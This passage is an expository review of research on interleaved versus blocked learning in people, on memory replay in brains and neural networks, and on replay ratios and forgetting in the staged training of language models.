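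Similarity between tasks makes both interleaved and blocked learning harder. In *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference* (Menghi, Vigano and colleagues, 2025), people learned a spatial task and a conceptual one. When the tasks were interleaved, people performed worse if the two had a similar underlying structure than if their structures differed. But Holton and colleagues found that people also overwrote similar rules, rather than different ones, after blocked training. Similarity alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to interleave or block two tasks.

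These experiments provide the least evidence about the effect of the delay before the test, which could matter most for the argument about everyday life. Most tested people within minutes of training. In the two that continued to the next day, interleaved learners showed no sign of catching up overnight, but one day is short compared with the years over which people keep a language or a trade. Classroom experiments are more informative because they often test students weeks later.

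### Long runs that return

The objection defeats one version of the argument about everyday experience. People who saw the two gardens in single blocks didn't see the first one again before the test, yet on average they scored higher than people who had returned to it constantly. Seeing the first garden again therefore can't explain how they remembered its rule for the length of the experiment. They might have rehearsed the rule in their heads, but a task signal that separates the two rules would explain the result at least as well.

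This evidence counts less against the idea that old tasks must return eventually. In several of the schedules that psychologists call blocked, each task comes back before learning is over, so as far as forgetting is concerned, these schedules are interleaved.

| Experiment | Run length in the blocked group | Return during training | Blocked group at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardens | 200 trials | None | Better |
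| Café and brew house | 40 stories | Once, after 40 other stories | Better |
| Colours and shapes | About 5 examples | In each of 14 rounds | Better |
| Moving dots | Gradual change over 100 trials | The first combinations become rare | Worse |

Daily life rarely makes people switch tasks every few seconds, as the interleaved groups had to. It is closer to the schedule of the stories, in which a situation lasts long enough for people to recognize what kind it is, gives way to others, and later returns. People's difficulty with rapid switching is therefore not evidence that they would do better if earlier situations never returned.

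These experiments also don't show that people need earlier tasks to return during training. People learned the two gardens without any such return, so they can keep a simple rule for a few minutes without it. Over months, the school Spanish results suggest that retention depends on how well people learned the material to begin with. To test directly whether returns are needed over that time, researchers could teach two groups the same tasks in blocks, bring the tasks back at intervals for only one group, and test both groups months later. The other group would need the same amount of additional training before the tasks stopped, to separate the effect of the returns from that of extra practice.

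## Interleaved practice in classrooms and motor training

In many classroom trials, students who practise several kinds of problem in a mixed order do better on a later test than students who practise one kind at a time. Psychologists call this the interleaving effect. It resembles the protection that interleaving gives a neural network, but students may fail after blocked practice because they never learned what the test requires, whereas a network that fails after blocked training has lost a task it had mastered.

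### Painters' styles

In the best-known demonstration, *Learning Concepts and Categories* (2008), Kornell and Bjork showed 120 students six landscapes or skyscapes by each of 12 artists, for three seconds each, with the artist's name underneath. Six artists were blocked, with each artist's paintings shown in a row, and the other six were interleaved. After counting backwards for 15 seconds, the students tried to name the artists of new paintings. On the first 12, they correctly named 61% of the interleaved artists and 35% of the blocked ones.

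Kornell and Bjork had expected blocking to work better, because seeing one artist's paintings in a row should make it easier to notice what they have in common. After the test, 78% of the students said that blocking had been at least as good as interleaving, although 78% had done better on the interleaved artists.

Forgetting within the session could explain some of the gap. In Kornell and Bjork's order, the last painting by a blocked artist came an average of 33 paintings before the end, compared with only eight or nine for an interleaved artist. At three seconds a painting, the difference is little more than a minute. The styles were also new to nearly everyone, so the experiment can't show the loss of something people already knew well.

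### How order directs attention

The psychologists Carvalho and Goldstone explain the effect by what people notice when they compare each example with the one before. Suppose two species of brown bird differ only in a stripe above the eye. If a student sees the striped species ten times in a row, the stripe is always there, and the student has little reason to treat it as more important than the brown back. If the species alternate, only the stripe changes, so the student is more likely to notice it.

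Blocked practice should help when members of a category look very different and the learner has to find what they share. A drum, a triangle and a xylophone look little alike, but seeing them one after another makes it easier to notice that the player strikes all three.

*Similarity matters* (Brunmair and Richter, 2019) pooled the results of 59 papers on blocked and interleaved learning. The table gives effects in standard deviations, and positive numbers favour interleaving.

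| Material | Effect of interleaving |
|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.67 |
| Photographs | 0.35 |
| Mathematical tasks | 0.34 |
| Explanatory texts | No clear effect |
| Tastes | No clear effect |
| Words | −0.39 |

In Brunmair and Richter's meta-analysis, the overall effect favored interleaving, at 0.42, or 0.29 after a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished. Blocked practice worked better when the material was words. In one of these studies, people learned invented concepts, defined by features such as "can fly" or "lives underground", from example words such as "eagle" and "cave". In another, they learned rules of French pronunciation. These studies were few, and Brunmair and Richter warn that the particular tasks may matter more than the use of words.

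Interleaving helped more when the categories resembled one another, as Carvalho and Goldstone's account predicts. It also helped more when the members of each category differed from one another, although the account favours blocking in those cases. Brunmair and Richter count both results as support for the account, but the second seems to conflict with their own description of it.

### Contrast and spacing

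Interleaving may help because it places contrasting examples next to each other, but it also spreads out the repetitions of each kind of material. People remember something better in the long run if they return to it after a delay than if they study it again at once. This spacing effect appears with many kinds of material, and even in sea slugs. Of the possible explanations, it is the closest to the argument about everyday experience, because it concerns how well people retain material they encounter again. Learners with fast and slow weights offer one possible mechanism for it.

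Brunmair and Richter compared the results of the few studies that had added pauses between pictures. When pictures followed one another immediately, the interleaving effect was 0.73. With pauses of 10 or 30 seconds, it fell to 0.22 and was no longer clearly different from zero. Pauses lengthen the spacing, so they should not have reduced the benefit if spacing produced it. They also make it harder to compare one picture with the next, so the result favours contrast as the explanation.

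Noh, Bjork and Preston (2024), in *General Knowledge and Detailed Memory Benefit From Different Training Sequences*, provide another reason to doubt that interleaving protects memory in general. They repeated the painting experiment but put a landmark, such as the Washington Monument, beside each painting to show where it hung. Interleaving again helped people identify the artists of new paintings, but blocking gave them better memory for which landmark went with which painting. Contrast can explain both results, because a run of paintings by one artist draws attention to how each differs from the others. If interleaving protected whatever people had learned, it should have improved their memory for the landmarks too.

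### Choosing a method in mathematics

A third explanation, from mathematics, is that interleaving gives students practice in choosing a method. In the blocked version of a sample exercise from *A Year of Desirable Difficulties* (Kremer, Gray-Lobe and colleagues, 2023), students turn eight fractions into percentages, which they can do without thinking about which method to use. The interleaved version also includes writing 65% as a fraction and listing all the factors of 120, so students have to work out what to do for each question, as in an exam.

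Rohrer, Dedrick and Burgess (2014), in *The benefit of interleaved mathematics practice*, tested 140 seventh-grade students on kinds of problem that are hard to confuse. For each interleaved kind, the first four problems appeared together in one assignment and the other eight appeared across later ones. On a surprise test two weeks after the nine weeks of practice, students scored 72% on the kinds they had interleaved and 38% on the kinds they had blocked. Contrast between similar-looking problems can't easily explain so large a gap. Practice in choosing a method can explain it, but so can spacing, because interleaving also spread the practice out.

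Rohrer and other colleagues then ran a larger randomised trial with 787 seventh-grade students in Florida, reported in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2020). According to the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that vets education research, students did eight worksheets on expressions, inequalities, graphs and circles over 103 days. Both groups got the same problems, mixed for one group and sorted by kind for the other. Five or ten days later, everyone did the same mixed review.

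About a month after the shared review, the students took an unannounced test. The interleaved group scored 61% and the blocked group 38%, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations, according to IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education. Because of the review, both groups had last practised each kind of problem equally recently. But there was no test after each block, so the trial can't show whether the blocked students had forgotten the methods or had never learned when to use them.

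A smaller study, described in the American Federation of Teachers article *Interleaving in Math*, comes closer to measuring forgetting. Seventh-grade students practised problems on graphs and slope. A day later, they scored 80% after interleaved practice and 64% after blocked practice. A month later, the scores were 74% and 42%. The blocked students seem to have forgotten more, as the spacing effect would predict, and overwriting by later lessons might have contributed. Across all their studies, Brunmair and Richter found no sign that the delay before the test matters, though they only compared delays under 20 minutes with longer ones.

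### Smaller effects in newer trials

Two newer trials lasted a full school year and found smaller benefits from interleaving. *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Matlen, 2026) reports preliminary results from 813 sixth- and seventh-grade students in eight US school districts. Four weeks after the last assignment, the interleaved classes were 0.18 standard deviations ahead, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

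Kremer and colleagues studied 687 fifth-grade pupils in Nigerian private schools, whose teachers follow scripted lessons on a tablet. The interleaved classes mixed each day's topic with others from the same term, mostly from the previous few lessons. On tests near the end of each term, they scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the other classes, and pupils who started out weaker gained most. But on a test of the whole year's work, the lead was only 0.03, compared with the 0.24 expected from the earlier results. The uncertainty range for that lead is wide, from 0.28 behind to 0.34 ahead.

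The interleaved pupils may have forgotten what they had gained, or the blocked pupils may have caught up. Kremer and colleagues think catching up is more likely, partly because the blocked classes did better on the final test than on the second- and third-term tests. Every class had weekly revision lessons and regular exams that included work from earlier terms, so both groups kept returning to old material over the year, and the "blocked" classes were blocked only within a lesson. The same is probably true of many schools. *Scaling cognitive principles to large-scale educational contexts* (2026), a report on another US trial, describes its blocked schedule as low-dose interleaving.

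This would fit the view that returning to material over weeks and months matters more for lasting memory than the order of problems within a lesson. The support is weak, however, because every class in the trial did this.

### Motor skills

Movement researchers call a similar pattern the contextual interference effect, in which people perform worse during mixed practice but better on a later test. In a classic 1979 experiment, Shea and Morgan taught people to knock down small barriers in three sequences. Those who practised one sequence at a time were faster during practice but slowest on later tests in random order.

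One explanation for the benefit of mixed practice is that switching makes people forget their plan for a movement, so they have to rebuild it at the next attempt, which strengthens their memory. If so, the benefit depends on some forgetting, whereas interleaving helps a neural network by stopping its weights from moving far from values that work for the other tasks.

*High contextual interference improves retention in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) pooled 54 studies that tested people at least a day after practice. Mixed practice clearly helped people retain laboratory tasks but made almost no difference to retention of real sports skills. The effect was large in people over 60, medium in younger adults and negligible in people under 18.

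Results are similar when the test requires a new version of the skill. *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and Solarská, 2024) found that mixed practice had an advantage of 0.75 standard deviations in laboratory studies and 0.34 in applied ones, though the applied result could have been due to chance. Nearly all of the 42 studies reviewed had serious weaknesses in their methods.

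*The Effects of Contextual Interference Learning* (Ammar, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2024) covered only sport and physical education. Of 183 results, 20% fitted the expected pattern. People who had mixed their practice retained their skill better between the end of practice and the later test, but their total improvement since the start was not reliably larger.

Individual studies still find the classic pattern, in which blocked practice produces higher scores at the end of training but lower scores on a later retention test. In *Contextual interference effects on volleyball serve acquisition* (2025), the blocked group's total score fell from 1,307 at the end of practice to 1,048 on the retention test, while the random-order group's fell only from 1,144 to 1,124.

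### When blocks undo earlier learning

To show overwriting, a study has to establish that people learned something and then lost it because of what they practised next. Some experiments on hearing come close. *Evidence that anterograde learning interference depends on the stage of learning of the interferer* (2023) describes a study in which people trained on two tasks that involved judging fluctuations in the loudness of a sound. When they did all the training on one task before the other, training on the second eliminated the next day's improvement on the first. When they alternated between the tasks every 60 or 120 trials, they improved on both. This is much like what happens in a neural network, although the skill they lost was only a few hours old.

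In another experiment, by contrast, people learned to judge two time intervals between sounds when they trained on one at a time, but alternating between the two prevented them from learning either.

The 2023 study found that blocked practice can also keep people from learning the next task. Listeners judged where a sound came from, using differences in either timing or loudness between the two ears. Those who did 300 trials on timing and then 300 on loudness showed almost no improvement in judging loudness by the next day. Those who switched every 60 trials improved about as much as people who had trained on loudness alone. Here interleaving clearly helped people learn a new task rather than retain an old one.

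Students who score lower after blocked practice may have forgotten how to solve some problems, or they may still know how to solve every kind but pick the wrong method. Classroom studies rarely separate these possibilities. If students still know the earlier material, an advantage for interleaving over days or weeks is therefore not by itself evidence that interleaving prevents overwriting.

### Planning a teaching schedule

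Teachers can use these results without knowing which explanation is right. A short block makes sense when a method is new and students can't yet carry it out. Rohrer and colleagues grouped four problems together, which is a reasonable model, though they did not test whether four is the best number. Blocks may also help when students need to find what very different examples have in common, or when two situations call for opposite rules, as in the café and brew house stories.

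Once students can carry out each method, teachers should mix the methods in exercises and put easily confused kinds of problems next to each other. Scores during practice will probably drop at first, and students may feel they are learning less, but neither is a good reason to return to blocked practice. The case for mixing is stronger for mathematics than for children's sport, where the measured benefit is close to zero.

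Old topics should then return after weeks and in later terms, not just in the next few lessons, though these trials don't establish the best interval. Some topics need no scheduled review because later lessons use them, as when students use fractions to learn percentages. Review time is better spent on topics that later lessons seldom use, such as the area of a circle, which students might otherwise not meet again until the exam.

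## Replay in the brain and in neural networks

In replay, a learner internally brings back old material that the environment no longer supplies, much as a student can revise the area of a circle alone if later lessons never return to it. Replay is the main rival to everyday recurrence as an explanation of human memory, because a brain that can interleave old and new material itself depends less on encountering them interleaved in the environment.

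### A fast store and a slow one

In 1957, Scoville and Milner described HM, a patient whose surgery had removed much of his hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain's temporal lobes. He formed almost no new memories of events and had lost his memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but his intelligence and older memories seemed intact. People with this kind of damage can still learn skills through practice, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror, and can slowly learn facts they encounter very often.

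Animal experiments show more clearly that memories go on changing after the event. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, discuss two studies in which rats learned something, such as which chamber they were shocked in, and then had surgery on the hippocampus after different delays. Rats that had the operation within a day performed at chance. Those that had it later remembered much better, although their memories were older. Waiting longer could not have helped if the brain only kept two copies that faded at different speeds, so some other part of the brain must have continued to learn after the experience. Recurrence can't easily explain this.

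According to the theory of complementary learning systems, that other part is the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Its connections hold general knowledge and skills, and each experience changes them only slightly. The hippocampus changes a lot after one or a few experiences. It stores a compressed version of the activity in the neocortex in a small share of its cells, each of which responds to a particular combination of things. Two similar events therefore activate mostly different cells, so storing one does little damage to the memory of the other.

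When part of an event comes up again, the hippocampus can fill in the rest and reactivate the original pattern in the cortex. McClelland and his co-authors call this reinstatement. It can happen when a person needs the memory, or during reminiscence, rest or sleep. Each reinstatement trains the cortex a little more, until the memory no longer depends on the hippocampus. For example, someone who watched the first moon landing at a family party may recall Neil Armstrong's words many times afterward. The cortex gradually learns the words, but the memory of the party fades unless the person recalls it too.

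### Why the cortex learns slowly

A cortex that learned quickly would not need a second store, but it would be poor at extracting general patterns. Suppose a weight has to settle on the average of some quantity $x$ that varies at random from one experience to the next. After each experience, it moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the latest value:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(x - w_{\text{old}})$$

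If $\eta$ is 1, the weight copies the latest experience. With smaller values, it eventually becomes as accurate as an average over $(2-\eta)/\eta$ separate experiences, which is 19 experiences when $\eta$ is 0.1 and 199 when $\eta$ is 0.01. But when $\eta$ is 0.01, a single experience moves the weight only 1% of the way toward the new value, so a learner with only slow weights would remember almost nothing of an event that happened once.

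In networks with several layers, small steps also help because changing one weight alters the effect of changing the others, so a large step can undo its own benefit.

McClelland and colleagues demonstrated the danger of fast learning with a network that the psychologist David Rumelhart had designed. Its inputs were a plant or animal and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and its outputs were all the correct completions, such as "grow", "move" and "fly". After 500 passes through facts about eight species, the network had grouped the species sensibly, with the two birds close together and both nearer to the fish than to the trees. Next they trained it on the penguin, a bird that can swim but can't fly.

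When the network trained on the penguin alone, it learned the penguin facts quickly but began to classify all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as able to swim and unable to fly. Its answers about birds worsened most, while those about fish improved slightly. When the penguin facts were mixed with the old ones, the network needed more presentations of the penguin to learn them, but its other answers hardly changed.

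The old facts in this simulation came from continued exposure, not from replay. In the 1995 theory, the hippocampus mainly keeps replaying the new memory, and everyday experience supplies much of the old material that is mixed with it. Later versions of the theory rely less on everyday experience because they assume that the cortex also reactivates old knowledge by itself during sleep.

### Replay during sleep

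The best early evidence for replay came from recordings in the rat hippocampus. During deep sleep and quiet rest, many hippocampal cells fire together in bursts that last about a tenth of a second. In 1994, Wilson and McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 cells at once and found that cells active together while a rat explored a place tended to fire together again in these bursts, even when the rat was resting somewhere else. The pattern was absent from sleep before the exploration, so it was not a fixed property of those cells.

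These recordings establish that traces of recent experience reappear in the hippocampus, but not that the bursts cause learning in the cortex or that sleep brings back old knowledge in the right proportions to protect it. In 1995, there was little direct evidence that the hippocampus reinstates patterns in the cortex.

How long replay continues is also uncertain. *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation* notes that brain-imaging studies of human replay cover only a day or two, whereas people can take years to consolidate a concept. In rats, replay of a place diminishes over several days as the place becomes familiar, which suggests that the brain may replay only recent, vulnerable memories. If so, replay could help people retain a new skill through the first week but would do little to preserve an old one for decades.

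Simulations show that sleep could in principle keep new learning from erasing old memories. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* describes a model brain that learned two sequences running in opposite directions through the same cells. Training on the new sequence would normally erase the old one, but when a period of sleep-like activity came before the old sequence was completely gone, both replayed spontaneously and each ended up with its own set of connections. This worked at least as well as interleaved training, without access to the training examples.

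In *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, a network learned one task, lost it while learning another, and then alternated between retraining on the first task and simulated sleep. It recovered the first task and kept the second. Both results depend on when sleep occurs, because sleep can only strengthen what is still stored in the weights.

### New facts that fit old knowledge

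In 2007, Tse and colleagues found that the cortex can sometimes learn fast. They trained rats to match six flavours with six places in an arena, so that a rat given one flavour at the start of a trial would look for food at the matching place. The rats took weeks to learn these six pairs, but then learned two new pairs, at places next to old ones, in a single session. Two days later, the researchers damaged the hippocampus of some rats. Those rats still remembered the old and new pairs but could not learn any more. Even healthy rats learned slowly again in an unfamiliar arena.

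This looked like a problem for a theory in which the cortex always learns slowly. McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, took the network that had difficulty learning about the penguin and trained it on a typical fish or a typical bird instead. The network learned either one quickly, with hardly any interference and no interleaving. The penguin had been difficult because it combined the properties of a bird with those of a fish.

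McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020), in *Integration of new information in memory*, explain why learning about a trout disrupts a network's existing knowledge less than learning about a penguin. The network only has to link the trout to its existing representation of fish. All the facts about the trout change the weights from the "trout" input in the same direction, so the error vanishes before the weights that all species share have changed much. Facts about the penguin move its input weights towards both birds and fish, which slows learning and leaves time for the shared weights to shift. Most new things are partly familiar, so the network can learn the familiar part at once and needs gradual, interleaved training only for the part that requires a new distinction.

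People also learn new material better when it fits what they already know. *Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory* lists experiments that found this with faces and places, objects in scenes, and film clips. Prior knowledge may therefore reduce how much replay or recurrence an adult needs.

### Replaying only what is similar

A brain could never finish replaying everything it knows after each new lesson, but it may not have to. New learning interferes little with old tasks that depend on different weights, so the learner can concentrate on replaying old material that resembles the new.

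In *Learning in deep neural networks and brains with similarity-weighted interleaved learning*, Saxena, Shobe and McNaughton (2022) took a network trained to classify small pictures of eight kinds of clothing, including sneakers and sandals, and trained it to classify boots as well. They measured each old class's similarity to boots by comparing the average activity that the two classes produced in the layer before the output. They then mixed old pictures in with the boots, choosing from each old class in proportion to its similarity to boots.

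| Training on boots | Pictures per pass | Boots | Sneakers and sandals | Other old classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots alone | 6,000 | 100% | 1% | 3% |
| All pictures of all classes | 54,000 | 93% | 88% | 84% |
| Small sample, every class equal | 350 | 82% | 91% | 84% |
| Small sample with extra boots, old classes equal | 350 | 93% | 79% | 80% |
| Small sample with extra boots, old classes by similarity | 350 | 94% | 91% | 84% |

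Similarity-weighted training matched full interleaving with 154 times fewer pictures per pass. It needed about twice as many passes, so total presentations fell by a factor of 77. But the equal sample of 350 protected the old classes just as well. Much of the reduction is therefore possible because a small sample of old pictures is enough to preserve what the network has learned. The weighting has the narrower benefit of making room for more boots without sacrificing the classes most at risk.

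The savings also appeared with photographs. A 19-layer network that had already learned 90 classes of CIFAR-100 learned to recognise trains with 95 times fewer presentations than full interleaving required. When Saxena and colleagues added ten classes of handwritten digits to the clothing network, the saving on boots rose from 77-fold to 163-fold, because digits have little in common with boots and the network needed few reminders of them. They infer that the saving could be enormous in a human brain, which knows vastly more categories, but this is a long extrapolation from 18 classes. The method chose its reminders from the full set of training pictures, so it saves more training time than storage.

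One hypothesis is that a new experience leaves the brain cells it activates slightly more excitable for a while. During the next sleep, the hippocampus would replay the new experience, while the cortex would spontaneously reactivate old memories that share those cells. This overlap would determine which old memories are replayed, so the brain would not need a separate way to select them.

### Four methods for machines

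The simplest method of replay in machines is rehearsal from a buffer of past examples. The buffer soon fills, so the program needs a rule for what to keep. With reservoir sampling, a buffer with room for $M$ examples stores the first $M$. After that, the $n$th example enters with probability $M/n$ and replaces a stored example chosen at random.

This gives every example so far the same chance of being in the buffer. Just before the $n$th example arrives, each earlier one is in the buffer with probability $M/(n-1)$. It then stays there with probability $1 - 1/n$, and the product of the two is $M/n$. If the buffer has 100 places, each of the first 1,000 examples has a 10% chance of being in it after the thousandth arrives. The method doesn't require the length of the stream in advance. But a task that supplied 1% of the stream will fill only about 1% of the buffer.

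Pseudorehearsal, which Anthony Robins proposed in 1995, needs no stored examples. Before the network learns something new, the program feeds it random inputs and records its outputs. The program then trains the network on these pairs along with the new material, so that it keeps responding as it did before.

How well pseudorehearsal works depends on the random inputs. For example, the first two-weight model has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), and its weights are (1, 1). It now has to output 0 for (1, 0). If the random input is (0, 1), the recorded output is 1, and training on both pairs leads to the weights (0, 1). The output for (1, 1) falls from 2 to 1, as it would without pseudorehearsal, because the recorded output doesn't depend on the weight that has to change. If the random input is (1, 1), training leads to the weights (0, 2), and the output for (1, 1) stays at 2.

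Generative replay deals with this by training a second network to produce realistic examples of past material. The old version of the main network can label these examples, and the new version trains on them together with the new task. The weak point is the generator, which must produce good imitations without forgetting how to imitate the earliest tasks. Saxena and colleagues add that such systems usually replay all old classes equally, which did worse in their tests than weighting them by similarity. They propose combining generative replay with similarity weighting, so that a program would store only the average activity for each class instead of thousands of pictures.

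In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, replay has a different purpose. Consecutive moments in a video game look nearly alike, so a program that learns from them in order is in effect training in long blocks. With experience replay, the program stores each step (the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation) and trains on stored steps drawn at random. *Modeling the function of episodic memory in spatial learning* explains that the deep Q-network, a game-playing system, used random draws to break up the correlations between consecutive steps and make training stable.

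Replay in rats follows paths, forwards or backwards, rather than running in random order. It sometimes takes shortcuts that the rat has never taken. Replay must therefore do more than shuffle old experience, and it may help the rat plan routes as well as remember them.

### Replay and natural recurrence compared

Replay and natural recurrence give a network the same kind of training step, but usually with different examples.

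| | Natural recurrence | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| What determines which material returns | The environment and the learner's habits | The rule for storing and choosing examples |
| Examples | Usually new ones of the same kind | The same ones again, or imitations |
| Storage | None | A buffer, a generator or a hippocampus |
| Share of frequent material | High | High, equal or low, depending on the rule |
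| Facts that have changed | Return in their new form | Return in their old form |

Replay's greatest advantage is control over what is rehearsed and how often, so a program can rehearse even a rare emergency every night. Experiences that recur naturally are more varied. Someone who sees a cup from new angles practises recognising cups in general, whereas a network that sees the same 20 stored pictures of cups thousands of times may memorise those pictures.

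The last row of the table matters when the world changes. If a friend has changed jobs, for example, meeting her again corrects the outdated memory of where she works, but replaying the last meeting strengthens that memory.

### Giving space to what seldom returns

Since the environment already rehearses common things, a buffer can concentrate on the rest. Reservoir sampling does the opposite, because it copies the proportions of the stream. A balanced buffer gives every class equal space. Hemati and colleagues go further with frequency-aware replay, which counts the stages $O_c$ in which each class $c$ has appeared and shares out the $M$ places in the buffer in inverse proportion:

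$$\text{places for class } c = M\,\frac{1/O_c}{\sum_j 1/O_j}$$

Suppose that in 100 stages, class A has appeared 100 times, class B 50 times and class C 25 times, with ten pictures of the class each time. The buffer has room for 210 pictures.

| Class | Pictures in the stream | Places, reservoir | Places, balanced | Places, frequency-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 120 | 70 | 30 |
| B | 500 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
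| C | 250 | 30 | 70 | 120 |

If the next 100 stages are similar and the program also replays 21 buffered pictures per stage, a network using reservoir sampling will train on 2,200 pictures from A and 550 from C, a ratio of four to one. With a balanced buffer, it will train on 1,700 from A and 950 from C. With frequency-aware replay, it will train on 1,300 and 1,450, so replay roughly cancels the imbalance in the stream. When a rare class has not yet supplied enough pictures to fill its places in the buffer, the program gives the spare places to more common classes.

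Hemati and colleagues tested the three rules on their CIFAR-100 streams of common and rare classes, where the balanced buffer had already done better than plain fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy when 10% and 50% of the classes were rare.

| Buffer rule | Absent classes, 10% rare | All classes, 10% rare | Absent classes, 50% rare | All classes, 50% rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 11.4% | 57.7% | 20.5% | 45.6% |
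| Balanced | 30.9% | 59.5% | 35.7% | 52.0% |
| Frequency-aware | 52.2% | 60.8% | 40.9% | 54.2% |

With few rare classes, the frequency-aware buffer raised accuracy on absent classes by 21 percentage points over the balanced buffer, and overall accuracy by about one point. The gain was smaller when half the classes were rare, because more of them shared the extra space. When 10% of classes were rare, combining the rule with a form of output masking raised accuracy on absent classes from 52.1% to 75.3% but lowered overall accuracy from 61.2% to 60.7%.

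Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how likely the material is to be needed, which is called its need probability. This is usually lower for rare material, so a learner meant to do well on an ordinary day should not give it so much space unless forgetting it would do serious harm. The rule also ignores how recently a class appeared. It counts appearances over the whole stream, so a class that appeared in every stage for years and then vanished keeps the smallest share of the buffer, even though new experience no longer refreshes it. An emigrant's first language would be in that position. Counting the time since the last appearance as well would help.

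### Events that happen once

Replay can explain how people remember an event that never recurs, such as a particular wedding. The hippocampus could store the event at once, and repeated reinstatement could then build it into the cortex. McClelland and colleagues describe this as a race between forgetting in the hippocampus and slow learning in the cortex. What the wedding had in common with other weddings needs little new learning, so the cortex usually learns it before the hippocampal trace fades. Details peculiar to that day tend to be lost, but even an arbitrary detail can last if the brain reinstates it often enough.

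However, replay may not preserve the details of memories. According to *Schemas provide a scaffold for neocortical integration of new memories over time*, human and animal studies indicate that richly detailed memories of events always depend on the hippocampus, while the cortex can come to support only the gist. If so, separate storage in the hippocampus protects the details, and replay transfers the gist to the cortex. Revisiting events through conversation and photographs may also help.

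Replay explains less about how people retain old knowledge. HM kept his remote memories without most of his hippocampus, so hippocampal replay can't have been essential to keeping them, though he also learned little that could overwrite them. By contrast, the brains of children adopted abroad could have replayed their first language every night, yet most of these children lost the use of it once they stopped hearing it. Either their brains did not replay the language often enough during sleep, or they prioritized the new one.

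## Data order and replay in the training of language models

A language model learns most of what it knows from shuffled text, then goes through several more stages of training that leave out much of that text. Training in blocks like these made the addition network of 1989 lose what it had learned earlier, but a language model can usually still translate simple text after a long stage of training on mathematics. The reasons for this difference affect how far the first premise applies to large networks and how much old material developers need to replay.

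### From shuffled text to separate stages

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. Developers shuffle this text, so pretraining is a form of joint training. Rare material still recurs only at long intervals, as it does in everyday life. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) puts the share of Basque in Common Crawl, a widely used collection of web pages, at 0.035%. If a model were trained on a representative sample of Common Crawl, about one token in every 2,900 would be Basque.

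After pretraining, a model often goes through mid-training on text closer to what the later stages will use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each stage has its own mix of data, and some stages cover a single subject, so the sequence is closer to blocked training than to interleaved training.

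Later blocks often include the same kinds of data as earlier ones, however. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes models from the chipmaker NVIDIA whose second round of fine-tuning repeats the general conversations from the first alongside new examples in mathematics, science and code. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek changed the way a finished model processes long texts and trained it on another 944 billion tokens, using the same mix of data as in an earlier stage. The model's test scores hardly changed.

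### Why later stages leave earlier learning in place

The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that this sequence of stages would not work at all if language models suffered much catastrophic interference. The first reason it gives for their resistance is size. In wider networks, the gradients of different tasks are closer to perpendicular, so a training step on one task barely changes the loss on the others. During pretraining, a larger model can also retain something rare until it next appears.

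The essay's other explanations are pretraining and smoother transitions between training stages. Pretrained models forget less than models that start from random weights, and this advantage grows with model size. Mid-training can make the change from web text to the material of later stages more gradual. Developers can also penalise the model for departing from its earlier predictions, or train only a small set of weights.

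The success of the stages is weaker evidence than it may seem, because developers look for damage and repair it. Experiments that vary one factor at a time are more informative. Marek and colleagues trained models of different sizes to the same loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish to a common level. The larger models forgot less, as one would expect from the essay.

Protection against forgetting seems to come from spare capacity rather than size itself. The more text Marek and colleagues used to train a model with 6 million weights, the more it forgot during fine-tuning. After 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per weight, it could no longer improve in Spanish without getting worse at English. Training uses computing power most efficiently at about 7 to 20 tokens per weight, but developers train some small models on up to 60,000 per weight because small models are cheaper to run. Pretraining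 can therefore protect a model against forgetting, but it can also leave the model no room to learn if it uses up the spare capacity.

Evidence is mixed on whether training only a small set of weights reduces forgetting. LoRA, the usual method, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In a test by Marek and colleagues with 205 million weights, LoRA learned less of the new material than ordinary fine-tuning and also forgot more of the old. By contrast, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that models that control robots learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning with little forgetting when the researchers combined LoRA, a large pretrained model and training on the model's own attempts. Removing any one of these brought catastrophic forgetting back.

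### The replay ratio

When a new stage differs from the old ones, the simplest protection is to mix some old material into it. The replay ratio $\rho$ is the share of old material in the mix. With $N$ new tokens, the number of old tokens is

$$N\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

With 100 billion new tokens and a replay ratio of 5%, the model trains on about 5.3 billion old tokens, because the 5% is a share of the whole mix of 105.3 billion. The last column of the table assumes that the old material is a representative sample of Common Crawl.

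| Replay ratio | Old tokens added to 100 billion new ones | Basque tokens among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 billion | 0.4 million |
| 5% | 5.3 billion | 1.8 million |
| 10% | 11.1 billion | 3.9 million |
| 50% | 100 billion | 35 million |

If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens, a replay ratio of 5% brings back only about one in 1,900 of them. The model therefore mostly sees the same kind of text again, with few exact repeats. Kotha and Liang draw fresh samples from the old sources, which they call distributional replay. This resembles natural recurrence in that similar material returns without being identical.

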